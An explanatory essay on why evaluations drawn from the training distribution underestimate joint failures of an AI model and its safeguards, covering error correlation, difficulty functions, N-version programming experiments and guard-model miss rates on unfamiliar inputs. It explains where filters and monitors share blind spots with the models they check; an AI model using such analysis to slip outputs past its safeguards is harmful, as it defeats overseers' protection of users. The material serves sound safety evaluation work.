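# Why evaluations drawn from the training distribution miss joint failures of an AI system and its safeguards

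## What a joint failure is and how its rate is usually estimated

A joint failure occurs when an AI system makes a harmful mistake and the safeguard meant to stop the mistake lets it through. Developers usually add filters, monitors, rule engines or human reviewers to an AI model, hoping that one part will catch another's mistakes. Harm then requires the model and its safeguard to fail on the same case, and how often that happens depends on more than their individual failure rates.

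Reliability engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In a review of their work, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) wrote that the main question about any piece of defensive code is how likely its failures are to coincide with the failures it should guard against.

### An assistant and its filter

A joint failure occurs when an AI system fails and every safeguard around it lets the failure through. The *system* is the AI model or agent whose behaviour somebody wants to keep safe. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop the system's failures before they do harm, and several safeguards around one system make a *stack*. For example, the system might be a chat assistant, with a filter as the safeguard that its answers pass through before the user sees them. If a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant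 complies, the system has failed, but the filter may still block the answer. It is a joint failure only if the filter lets the answer reach the user.

Filters of this kind are ordinary products. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the language model of that name, which Meta released in 2023 to label a user's message or an assistant's reply safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a filter with two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reads those and blocks the high-risk responses. The second tier receives only what the first has flagged, so a miss by either one is a miss by the filter, and the two tiers count as one safeguard rather than two.

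*Coverage* is the share of the system's own failures that the safeguard stops. The term comes from reliability engineering. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), a study of spacecraft electronics, defines it as the conditional probability that a system detects a fault, given that the fault exists. Because coverage is conditional on the system's own failures, it does not measure how the safeguard treats harmless answers or bad answers that another model might have written. A safeguard that blocks every answer would be useless but still have perfect coverage.

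### Where the test cases come from

A failure rate is always a rate over some mix of inputs. The mix a product receives in use is its *operating distribution*, Q, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Evaluators draw their cases from the *test distribution*, P. Littlewood and colleagues point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. Test results predict performance in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use.

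For AI models, P and Q often differ, and they can differ in more than one direction. Some test sets are too hard. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for stress-testing but poor for forecasting. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared it with a simple alternative in which the new model writes the next reply in recent real conversations. The study looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency in use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the two methods could be compared, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to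 chance.

Other test sets are too familiar. A test is *in-distribution* when its cases resemble the data on which developers trained the component, and for safeguards this is the normal state of affairs. The way Llama Guard came about shows why. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published, had one of Meta's own models answer them, and asked an in-house team to label the results according to a single list of risk categories. That gave 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Then they split the collection at random, three parts for training and one for evaluation. The evaluation quarter therefore had the same source, the same answering model, the same labellers and the same rules as the rest. (They also scored the filter on two public benchmarks with other sources and other rules.)

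Recent work still draws training and test sets from the same source. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for guard models that judge images as well as text, annotated one large pool and then divided it into training and held-out sets. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for open-weight models, splits each benchmark about 60 to 40 and acknowledges that its scores therefore measure generalization within the suite of benchmarks, not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

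Using a random split is reasonable, because labels are expensive and the split tests whether the classifier has learned more than the particular examples in its training set. It doesn't test how the classifier does on material from elsewhere. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on a collection of 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A representative detector scored 0.997 on held-out samples from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin kept each whole dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report a similar drop for one guard design. Its score on the test portion of ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations,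 was 83.7 after training on ToxicChat and about 70 after training on either of two other datasets.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose an evaluator knows how often the system fails, pA, and how often the safeguard misses a bad output, pB. The usual estimate of the joint failure rate is the product, pA × pB. This is called the *independence prediction* because it is correct when a failure by one part makes the other neither more nor less likely to fail.

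Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives numbers for the same argument, using two safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. A rule engine misses 13.4% of the actions it should block, and a language model acting as judge misses 10.5%. If their errors are independent, the two together should miss about 1.4%. This calculation is appealing because it implies that two mediocre filters make one good one, and because each team can measure its own component without waiting for the other, but Littlewood and colleagues warned against it for conventional software. If two program versions each fail once in a thousand demands, that alone does not show that the pair fails once in a million.

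Developers often publish separate results for a model and its safeguards and leave the reader to multiply the failure rates. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's refusals on one collection of prompts and the misuse monitor's performance on another, a constructed mix of borderline production cases, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, gives the corresponding figures for ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product. Training averted bad outputs on 88% of one test set and 97% of another, and the monitor scored 84% on a third. If that 84% is read as a catch rate, the monitor missed 16%, and multiplying this by the 12% or 3% that training failed to avert gives a joint failure rate of about 2% or about 0.5%. Neither number is the failure rate on any actual set of cases.

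OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, and its red teams attack the model and its safeguards together. Separate training is a reason to hope that the safeguards' failures are only weakly correlated, but it doesn't show how correlated they are.

### The exact formula

The product needs a correction term, and the term has an exact form. For each input, write 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, and keep a second record of the same kind for the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity for two safeguards, and it holds for any two such records:

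P(both fail) = pA·pB + φ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is the independence prediction. The square root is the product of the two records' standard deviations, since a yes-or-no quantity that comes out "yes" with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). φ is the *error correlation*, the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns of ones and zeros. Correlation is defined as the covariance, P(both fail) − pA·pB, divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging this definition gives the formula, which therefore holds regardless of how AI models or filters work. When φ is zero, the joint failure rate equals the product pA·pB. When φ is positive, joint failures are more common than the product implies, for instance because some inputs are hard for almost any component. A negative φ would make joint failures rarer than under independence, because the filter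 would fail less often on inputs where the assistant fails than on other inputs.

Both records must cover the same inputs, which takes some care for a system and its filter. If the assistant answered a prompt harmlessly, the filter had no bad answer to miss. One way to fill the gap is to give the filter a bad answer to that prompt from another source and check whether it flags it. Two safeguards in a stack are easier to compare because both can be tested on the same bad cases. Yang therefore counts misses only on the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula describes components working in parallel on one input. In a real stack the safeguards run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt changes the next one's input.

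### A worked example

An assistant fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, so pA is 1%. Its filter misses 5% of a standard library of bad outputs, a fixed collection assembled in advance. Multiplying the 100 failures by this miss rate gives an estimate of 100 × 0.05 = 5 leaks.

The filter misses 30 of the 100 bad answers that this assistant actually gave, so six times as many harmful answers reach users as predicted. The filter's coverage is 70% rather than 95%.

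How large a correlation does that take? Suppose that the filter would also miss 5% of bad answers across all 10,000 prompts, so that the library was a fair sample. The joint failure rate is 0.003, the product is 0.0005, and the square root comes to about 0.0217. Dividing the difference by the square root gives φ ≈ 0.115. In many fields a researcher would shrug at a correlation of that size. Here is what other values would do with the same pA and pB:

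| φ | Leaks per 10,000 inputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 84% |
| 0.115 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 48 | 52% |
| 0.438 | 100 | 0% |

The table stops at 0.438 because that is the maximum φ for these failure rates. Two records can correlate perfectly only if their failure rates are equal. For unequal rates, Yang gives the maximum as √(pA(1−pB) / (pB(1−pA))), where pA is the smaller. A φ that looks small can therefore be a large fraction of its maximum. This effect grows as the assistant improves. If the assistant failed on only one input in 10,000, a φ of 0.01 would raise the filter's miss rate on those failures from 5% to about 27%.

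The 30 leaks could also have occurred because the library was too easy, and the filter would miss 30% of bad answers to these prompts whoever wrote them. In that case φ is zero and multiplying the rates was valid, but 5% was the wrong miss rate to use. Users are no better off. Correlated failures call for a filter with different blind spots, while this case calls for a better filter and a more representative library.

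Miss rates vary widely with the choice of library. In *NodeSyn* (2026), a study of synthetic test data, one guard model let through 13.69% of human-written self-harm queries and 56.35% of generated queries that were more nuanced and context-dependent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of prompts newly created for the study. The new set had just 145 prompts, and accuracy counts false alarms as well as misses. Another guard model lost only about six points, so the size of the drop is better evidence about Qwen3Guard-8B than about guard models in general.

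The joint failure rate is exactly pA × (1 − coverage), so using coverage removes the need to estimate φ or rely on a library. But measuring coverage requires collecting the system's own failures on inputs like those it will meet in use, and a good system produces few of them. A library is available from the first day, which is probably a bigger reason people use the 5% figure than any belief in independence.

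A correlated filter is still worth having. In the example, it cuts the harmful answers from 100 to 30. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits, so correlation reduces the gain without removing it. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which a backup version of a program masked about 70% of the failures that the primary version would have had alone. But correlation makes the forecast too low. A developer who could tolerate ten leaks would have released this assistant because the forecast was five, when the actual number was 30.

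How much more often do an AI system and its safeguard fail together than their separate failure rates predict, and why do tests that resemble the training data miss the difference? How can evaluators find these joint failures before users do, and estimate their rate, or at least put an upper limit on it?

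## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

Engineers used redundancy in hardware long before they used it in software, and they learned that separate devices can fail for a single reason. Two pumps wear out at different times, but both stop at once if their shared power supply fails or a flood reaches them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A condition that makes two or more components fail together is called a *common cause*.

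### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. Suppose a reactor has two identical shutdown channels, either of which is enough to stop it, and each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. But if β is 0.1, a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, so both channels fail from a common cause on 0.1 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. The other failures coincide by chance on fewer than 1 demand in a million, so the total joint failure rate is about 100 times what independence predicts.

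When two components have the same low failure rate, β is almost equal to the error correlation φ, which is about 0.1 in the example. Improving the components therefore reduces joint failures by less than it would if the failures were independent. If engineers halve each component's failure rate and β stays the same, the joint failure rate falls by half instead of three quarters.

For hardware, engineers can estimate β from records of how similar equipment has failed. Estimating it for software is harder. Every copy of a program contains the same design faults, but running a second copy can still prevent some failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many faults caused failures only in particular internal states, and the two copies were rarely in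 the same state.

A more ambitious remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Its advocates hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. The beta factor can measure how much the programs' failures overlap, but it doesn't explain why programs with no common parts would fail together.

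### Independent programs, dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately built components fail on the same inputs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. If a very large number of teams, all working in the same way, each wrote a program from the same specification, some share of the programs would fail on each input x. That share is the *difficulty function*, θ(x), and it is also the probability that a program picked at random from this population fails on x.

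Now pick two programs at random, each without regard to the other, which is a strict version of what "independently developed" means. Hold the input fixed at x. The first program fails with probability θ(x), the second fails with probability θ(x), and the two picks have nothing to do with each other, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x)²

On any fixed input, then, the two programs fail independently. In use, however, the input varies. Averaging over the operating distribution gives each program a failure rate of E[θ], and it gives the pair a joint failure rate of E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

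P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the independence prediction. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

For example, suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent. These are the same figures as for the reactor channels, although the programs share no power supply or code. If the first program fails, the input must belong to the 1% where θ is 0.1, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

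The factor of 100 is the reciprocal of the hard inputs' share, so it grows as that share shrinks. If better training for the teams cut that share from 1% to 0.1%, each program would fail on 1 input in 10,000, and both would fail together on 1 in 100,000. Both rates would be ten times lower, but assuming independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that failures can be far from independent even when they are rare, because the dependence comes from the variation in θ, not from its level. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

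Shared failures can make majority voting much less effective. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and calculated how many programs a majority vote needs to bring that rate below one in a billion. If failures were independent, the vote would need five programs, but in their model it needs seventeen. Seventeen is only an illustration, because nobody had measured such a distribution and they had to invent one. They also found that on any input where each program is more likely than not to fail, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

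The model describes an average over all the pairs that the process could produce. A particular pair may do much better, and its two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs. For two existing programs, the exact formula with φ still gives the joint failure rate. The difficulty function adds a reason to expect φ to be positive before anyone has tested the pair.

### Building the second component differently

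An AI model and its filter do not come from the same process, and engineers can also make two programs differ on purpose by requiring different languages, algorithms or test methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in 1989. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, each method of building has its own difficulty function. For a system and its safeguard, θA(x) is the chance that a system built by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) is the chance that a safeguard built by method B misses the failure. The same averaging now gives

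P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It can also be negative, like φ but unlike a variance.

For the covariance to be negative, safeguard B must do better than its own average on the inputs where A is weak. Working differently from A is not enough. Suppose that A's difficulty is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, as before, and that B's is 0.1 on some other set that also makes up 1% of inputs. If the two sets are unrelated, about 1% of A's hard inputs will also be hard for B, so the covariance is zero and independence holds. If half of A's hard inputs are hard for B, the joint failure rate is 50 times the rate predicted under independence. Even a 2% overlap doubles it. The covariance is negative only if the overlap is below 1%.

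If a developer could establish a negative covariance between two components' failures, the joint failure rate predicted by assuming independence would be a safe upper limit. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real product. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of data, from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they describe the case as contrived.

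Using different methods is still worthwhile when the covariance is positive. If two programs built with method A are as reliable together as two built with method B, a pair with one of each is on average at least as reliable. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that B may fail on very different inputs from A and still be so unreliable overall that two A programs would make a better pair. A developer choosing a filter faces the same trade-off between accuracy and difference from the model.

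### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The theory leaves open how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. In the simplified missile-defence task, each program received simulated radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

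The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out shared faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference.

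The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors, gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

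The published counts for individual pairs are more striking than the total. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about 0.3 times, but they failed together 323 times. As a backup, the Irvine program would have covered none of the Virginia program's failures, even though its measured failure rate was below 0.1%.

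Students at one university might share habits, but that does not explain the result. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson describe two of these faults in detail:

- Several conditions involve comparing angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, yet the fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.
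- To test whether three points lie on a line, some programmers computed the angle at one of them and checked whether it was zero. They forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

A shared mistake therefore need not produce many joint failures, and components can fail together without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. These faults had in common the kind of input that triggered them. Finding no common error in two components' code or instructions therefore does not show that they fail on different inputs.

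### The dispute

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who was a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one.

The most important objection was that the students had worked carelessly. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and the critics thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the 200 tests served only to admit programs to the experiment. They also pointed to the average failure rate of 0.07%, which was far lower than the rates the UCLA group had published for its earlier programs. Knight and Leveson thus answered the charge of low quality,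 but not the conjecture that a stricter process would have made the failures less correlated.

The critics also said they had obtained a different result in a UCLA study of six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, there was only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults, whereas a voter responds to failures, and that the UCLA group had never tested whether failures were independent. After acceptance, the UCLA researchers found eleven more faults, including another identical pair. The numbers are tiny, but the higher proportion of identical faults after acceptance fits a suggestion in the original experiment that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves the shared ones.

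Avizienis and a colleague also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 for the one used at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to differ. One critic argued that a vote fails only when a majority of programs give *similar* wrong answers. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no usable answer.

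The best evidence came from a NASA-led replication in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team that analysed the failures, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Still, the critics were partly right that method matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner process greatly reduced the number of coincident failures. Fewer coincident failures make a system safer, but they do not show that the programs fail independently, because each program's own failure rate may have fallen too.

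Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one problem, and said that N-version programming might still work. It did help, cutting the average failure rate from 0.07% for single programs to about 0.004% for majority votes of three.

### Programs written by language models

Cost used to limit these experiments because each additional program needed another programmer. Language models have removed that limit, and in 2026 several groups repeated the experiments with programs written by AI.

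Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, stayed closest to the original. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Combining five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Here are the two experiments side by side, with all failures counted over a million inputs:

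| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row follows from the individual failure rates. A vote of three fails when at least two members fail, so if members failed independently, the expected number of failed votes would be roughly the sum of the joint failures expected for each of the three pairs.

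The agents' programs failed together on 3.7 times as many inputs as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs, so by this measure the agents look closer to independence. They look much further from it when the programs vote, with failures at roughly 400 times the prediction, compared with 40 times for the students. The results differ because the first measure counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or a dozen, and the agents' programs tended to fail many at a time. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, an error correlation of 1. In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent products.

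Ron and colleagues traced most of these failures to one geometry problem. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is determined by the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle passing through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, so the program wrongly concludes that the points do not fit. The models that wrote these programs came from different companies but may have learned from much of the same text, a possible common cause discussed in a later section.

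A single forty-year-old specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared how often pairs of programs failed the same test with how often they would if each program's failures fell on tests at random. On average, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and no combination of models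 beat the best single model.

The baseline used by Nogueira and colleagues treats all the tests in a group as equally hard, so the overlap they found includes the effect Eckhardt and Lee predicted for programs written in complete isolation. The overlap therefore does not show that the models influenced each other or copied a common source. Nogueira and colleagues did separate ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, and their measure of overlap rose from 2.04 to 3.39 on the edge cases. Most of that rise is probably an artefact, because the measure grows with the square root of the number of tests for a given error correlation, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

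For one problem, reading the code showed that most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying flaw, although their failures followed 16 different patterns. These programs relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

Almeida and colleagues tested the Littlewood–Miller idea by pairing programs written by 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were common. They divided the failure rate of a single program by the failure rate of a pair. If programs failed independently, this ratio would be one divided by the single program's failure rate, or 100,000 on a divisibility problem where single programs failed once in 100,000 runs. The ratio on that problem was 212 for two human programs, 119 for two AI programs, and 407 for a mixed pair, so mixing the sources helped but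 the result was still far from independence.

On another problem, about a simple number sequence, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independence would predict. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. The two difficulty functions differed greatly. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models did. The most extreme ratios are unreliable, because Almeida and colleagues reached low failure rates by discarding the worst programs, and a single fault can dominate the failures that remain. They could detect the negative covariance only because they ran thousands of programs from each source on the same tests. A developer with one model and one filter has a single draw from each process and cannot estimate either difficulty function, so they can learn how the pair's failures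 overlap only by measuring them together.

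## How a test set that resembles the training data hides joint failures

Measuring a system and its safeguard together shows how their failures overlap on the inputs in the test set. If both are weak on a kind of input that the test set lacks, the measured joint failure rate can be hundreds of times too low, even when the measured failure rate of each part is nearly right.

### Why the joint rate is more sensitive

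The joint failure rate is the average of θA(x)·θB(x), the product of the two difficulty functions, over the inputs that occur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, turned this average into a sum that an engineer can calculate. They studied a reactor protection system with two channels and sorted the demands on it into fewer than 20 types, according to the equipment that each type requires. The joint failure rate is then

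P(both fail) = Σ (share of type i) × (A's failure rate on type i) × (B's failure rate on type i)

The formula assumes that the two channels fail independently within each type. If some demands of a type are harder than others for both channels, the sum is too low.

Suppose that a system receives routine and unusual inputs, and that the system and its safeguard each fail on 0.1% of the routine ones and 50% of the unusual ones. The safeguard counts as failing on an input if it would miss a bad answer to that input. Unusual inputs make up 0.1% of use, and the test set contains none of them. The last column of the table shows what happens if unusual inputs later grow to 1% of use.

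| | Test set | Use, 0.1% unusual | Use, 1% unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each part | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.60% |
| Joint failures per million inputs | 1 | 251 | 2,501 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 83% | 58% |
| Error correlation φ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Because the test has no unusual inputs, it understates each part's failure rate by a third, which many developers would tolerate, but it understates the joint failure rate by a factor of about 250. Each part is 500 times as likely to fail on an unusual input as on a routine one, so both are 500 × 500 = 250,000 times as likely to fail together. Unusual inputs therefore cause a third of each part's failures but 99.6% of the joint failures.

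Running the two parts together on this test set does not reveal the problem, because they fail independently on routine inputs. The evaluator measures a φ of zero and concludes that multiplying the failure rates is safe. Even if the evaluator knew that each part's true failure rate in use was 0.15%, multiplying the two rates would give about 2 per million, still more than 100 times lower than the true joint failure rate.

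When the share of unusual inputs grows from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps because the product reaches a new group of users, each part fails four times as often. The joint failure rate rises almost tenfold because nearly all joint failures come from unusual inputs. No failure rate can rise more than tenfold if no type of input becomes more than ten times as common.

The factor of 250 depends on the numbers chosen. If each part failed on 10% of unusual inputs instead of 50%, the test would understate the single rates by 9% and the joint rate by a factor of 11. The effect also requires inputs that are hard for both parts. If the safeguard missed 0.1% of bad answers to every kind of input, the joint failure rate in use would be only 1.5 times the test result, the same increase as in the system's own failure rate. Bishop and colleagues cite Littlewood and Miller's general rule that if one component is equally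 likely to fail on every input, the two fail independently, however much the other's chance of failure varies between inputs.

### How many clean tests are enough

A test set drawn at random from real use contains unusual inputs in the right proportion, but it may contain too few to reveal a joint failure. If the joint failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no joint failure in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The standard upper limit on q, used by Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, is the value at which this probability falls to a chosen level. For 95% confidence, that level is 5% and the limit is about 3/n. Nuclear engineers routinely use this calculation, which requires about 4,600 tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that protection software fails at most once in 1,000 demands.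 The software at the Sizewell B power station in Britain went through 5,000 tests.

In the two-class example, where unusual inputs make up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 2,000 real inputs contains on average two unusual inputs and three system failures. About 60% of such samples contain no joint failure. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This equals the system's own failure rate, so an evaluator cannot tell from the count of joint failures alone that the safeguard stops anything. The evaluator would need about 12,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. Supporting the claim of one in a million, which the test set of routine inputs seemed to justify, would take three million inputs with no joint failure.

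An evaluator learns more per case by counting how many of the system's own failures the safeguard catches, but those failures are rare. Suppose the system fails 15 times and the safeguard catches all 15. Its coverage could still be as low as 82%, because a safeguard with that coverage would catch all 15 about 5% of the time. In the example, the evaluator would have to run about 10,000 inputs to collect 15 failures, and the safeguard, with its true coverage of 83%, would get a perfect score about one time in sixteen. To show by the same standard that coverage is at least 99%, the evaluator would need to see the safeguard catch about 300 failures in a row, which would require about 200,000 inputs.

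Random testing is inefficient here because most inputs have no bearing on the question. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small monitoring program whose fault can occur only in a region that makes up 0.57% of its inputs. Only one random test in 176 lands in that region, so a test drawn from inside it is 176 times as informative. The contrast is greater in the two-class example, where a dozen unusual inputs would produce at least one joint failure 97% of the time, while 2,000 random inputs would do so only 40% of the time. Ray and Thakkar stress that finding a failure shows only that it can happen, not how often. An evaluator who deliberately picks hard inputs has to reweight the results to get a rate, as a later section explains.

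The usual limit of 3/n on the failure rate also assumes that the test cases have the same mix as real use. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers run 3,000 tests across five classes of demand without a failure, which gives a limit of 0.1%. One class gets only six of the tests because the engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of use. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the limit rises to 4%, because six tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. Running another 300 tests of that class, a 10% increase in the total, would have kept the limit at about 0.22%.

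If a class of inputs has no tests, every input in it might cause a joint failure, so the upper limit on the joint failure rate is at least that class's share of use. In the two-class example, no number of routine tests can bring the limit below 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the rate measured on the test set.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, an earlier paper by Bishop, suggests how to spread tests when the future mix of inputs is unknown. Its example is a small program with two branches of equal length. If one branch runs in 1% of the tests but half the time in use, the upper bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If the tests exercise both branches equally, the bound stays the same for any mix of use. The result assumes that each line of code is equally likely to contain a fault and that the evaluator can see the branches. A language model has no such branches,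 so an evaluator has to guess which classes of input matter, and the tests are most likely to omit classes that nobody thought of.

### Unbiased samples

A random sample of real use gives an unbiased estimate of how often an AI system and its safeguards fail together, whether or not the sample resembles the training data. If real use closely resembles the training data, an in-distribution test is a good test. Such a test hides joint failures only if real use differs from the training data, so that the test set has too few of the inputs on which both the system and its safeguards are weak, or if the sample is too small to include those inputs.

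A test set can be too small, lack a class of cases, or contain the wrong mix of cases, and these problems need different remedies. Collecting more cases from the same source fixes a small sample but doesn't add a missing class. It also makes the omission harder to notice, because the confidence interval narrows around a wrong estimate. Sampling from real traffic corrects the mix only while the traffic stays the same, and it isn't possible before release.

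How much any of this matters for AI depends on how far real safeguards weaken on unfamiliar inputs, which researchers have measured many times.

### Equal on familiar data, different on new data

In 2020, before language models were common products, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described the general problem and named it *underspecification*. They trained sets of models that differed in little more than the random numbers used at the start of training. The models scored almost equally on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently on stress tests, so the standard test did not show which one would do well in use.

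Two years later, Christina Baek and colleagues reported a pattern they called *agreement on the line*. For many shifts from familiar to new data, plotting neural networks' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the familiar data gives a straight line, on a suitable scale. In those cases, the rate at which two networks agree with each other follows the same line. So if two networks agree as often as they are right on familiar data, they will also agree as often as they are right on new data. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each 70% accurate on the new data and agree on 70% of it, they are both wrong on 15% of cases, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

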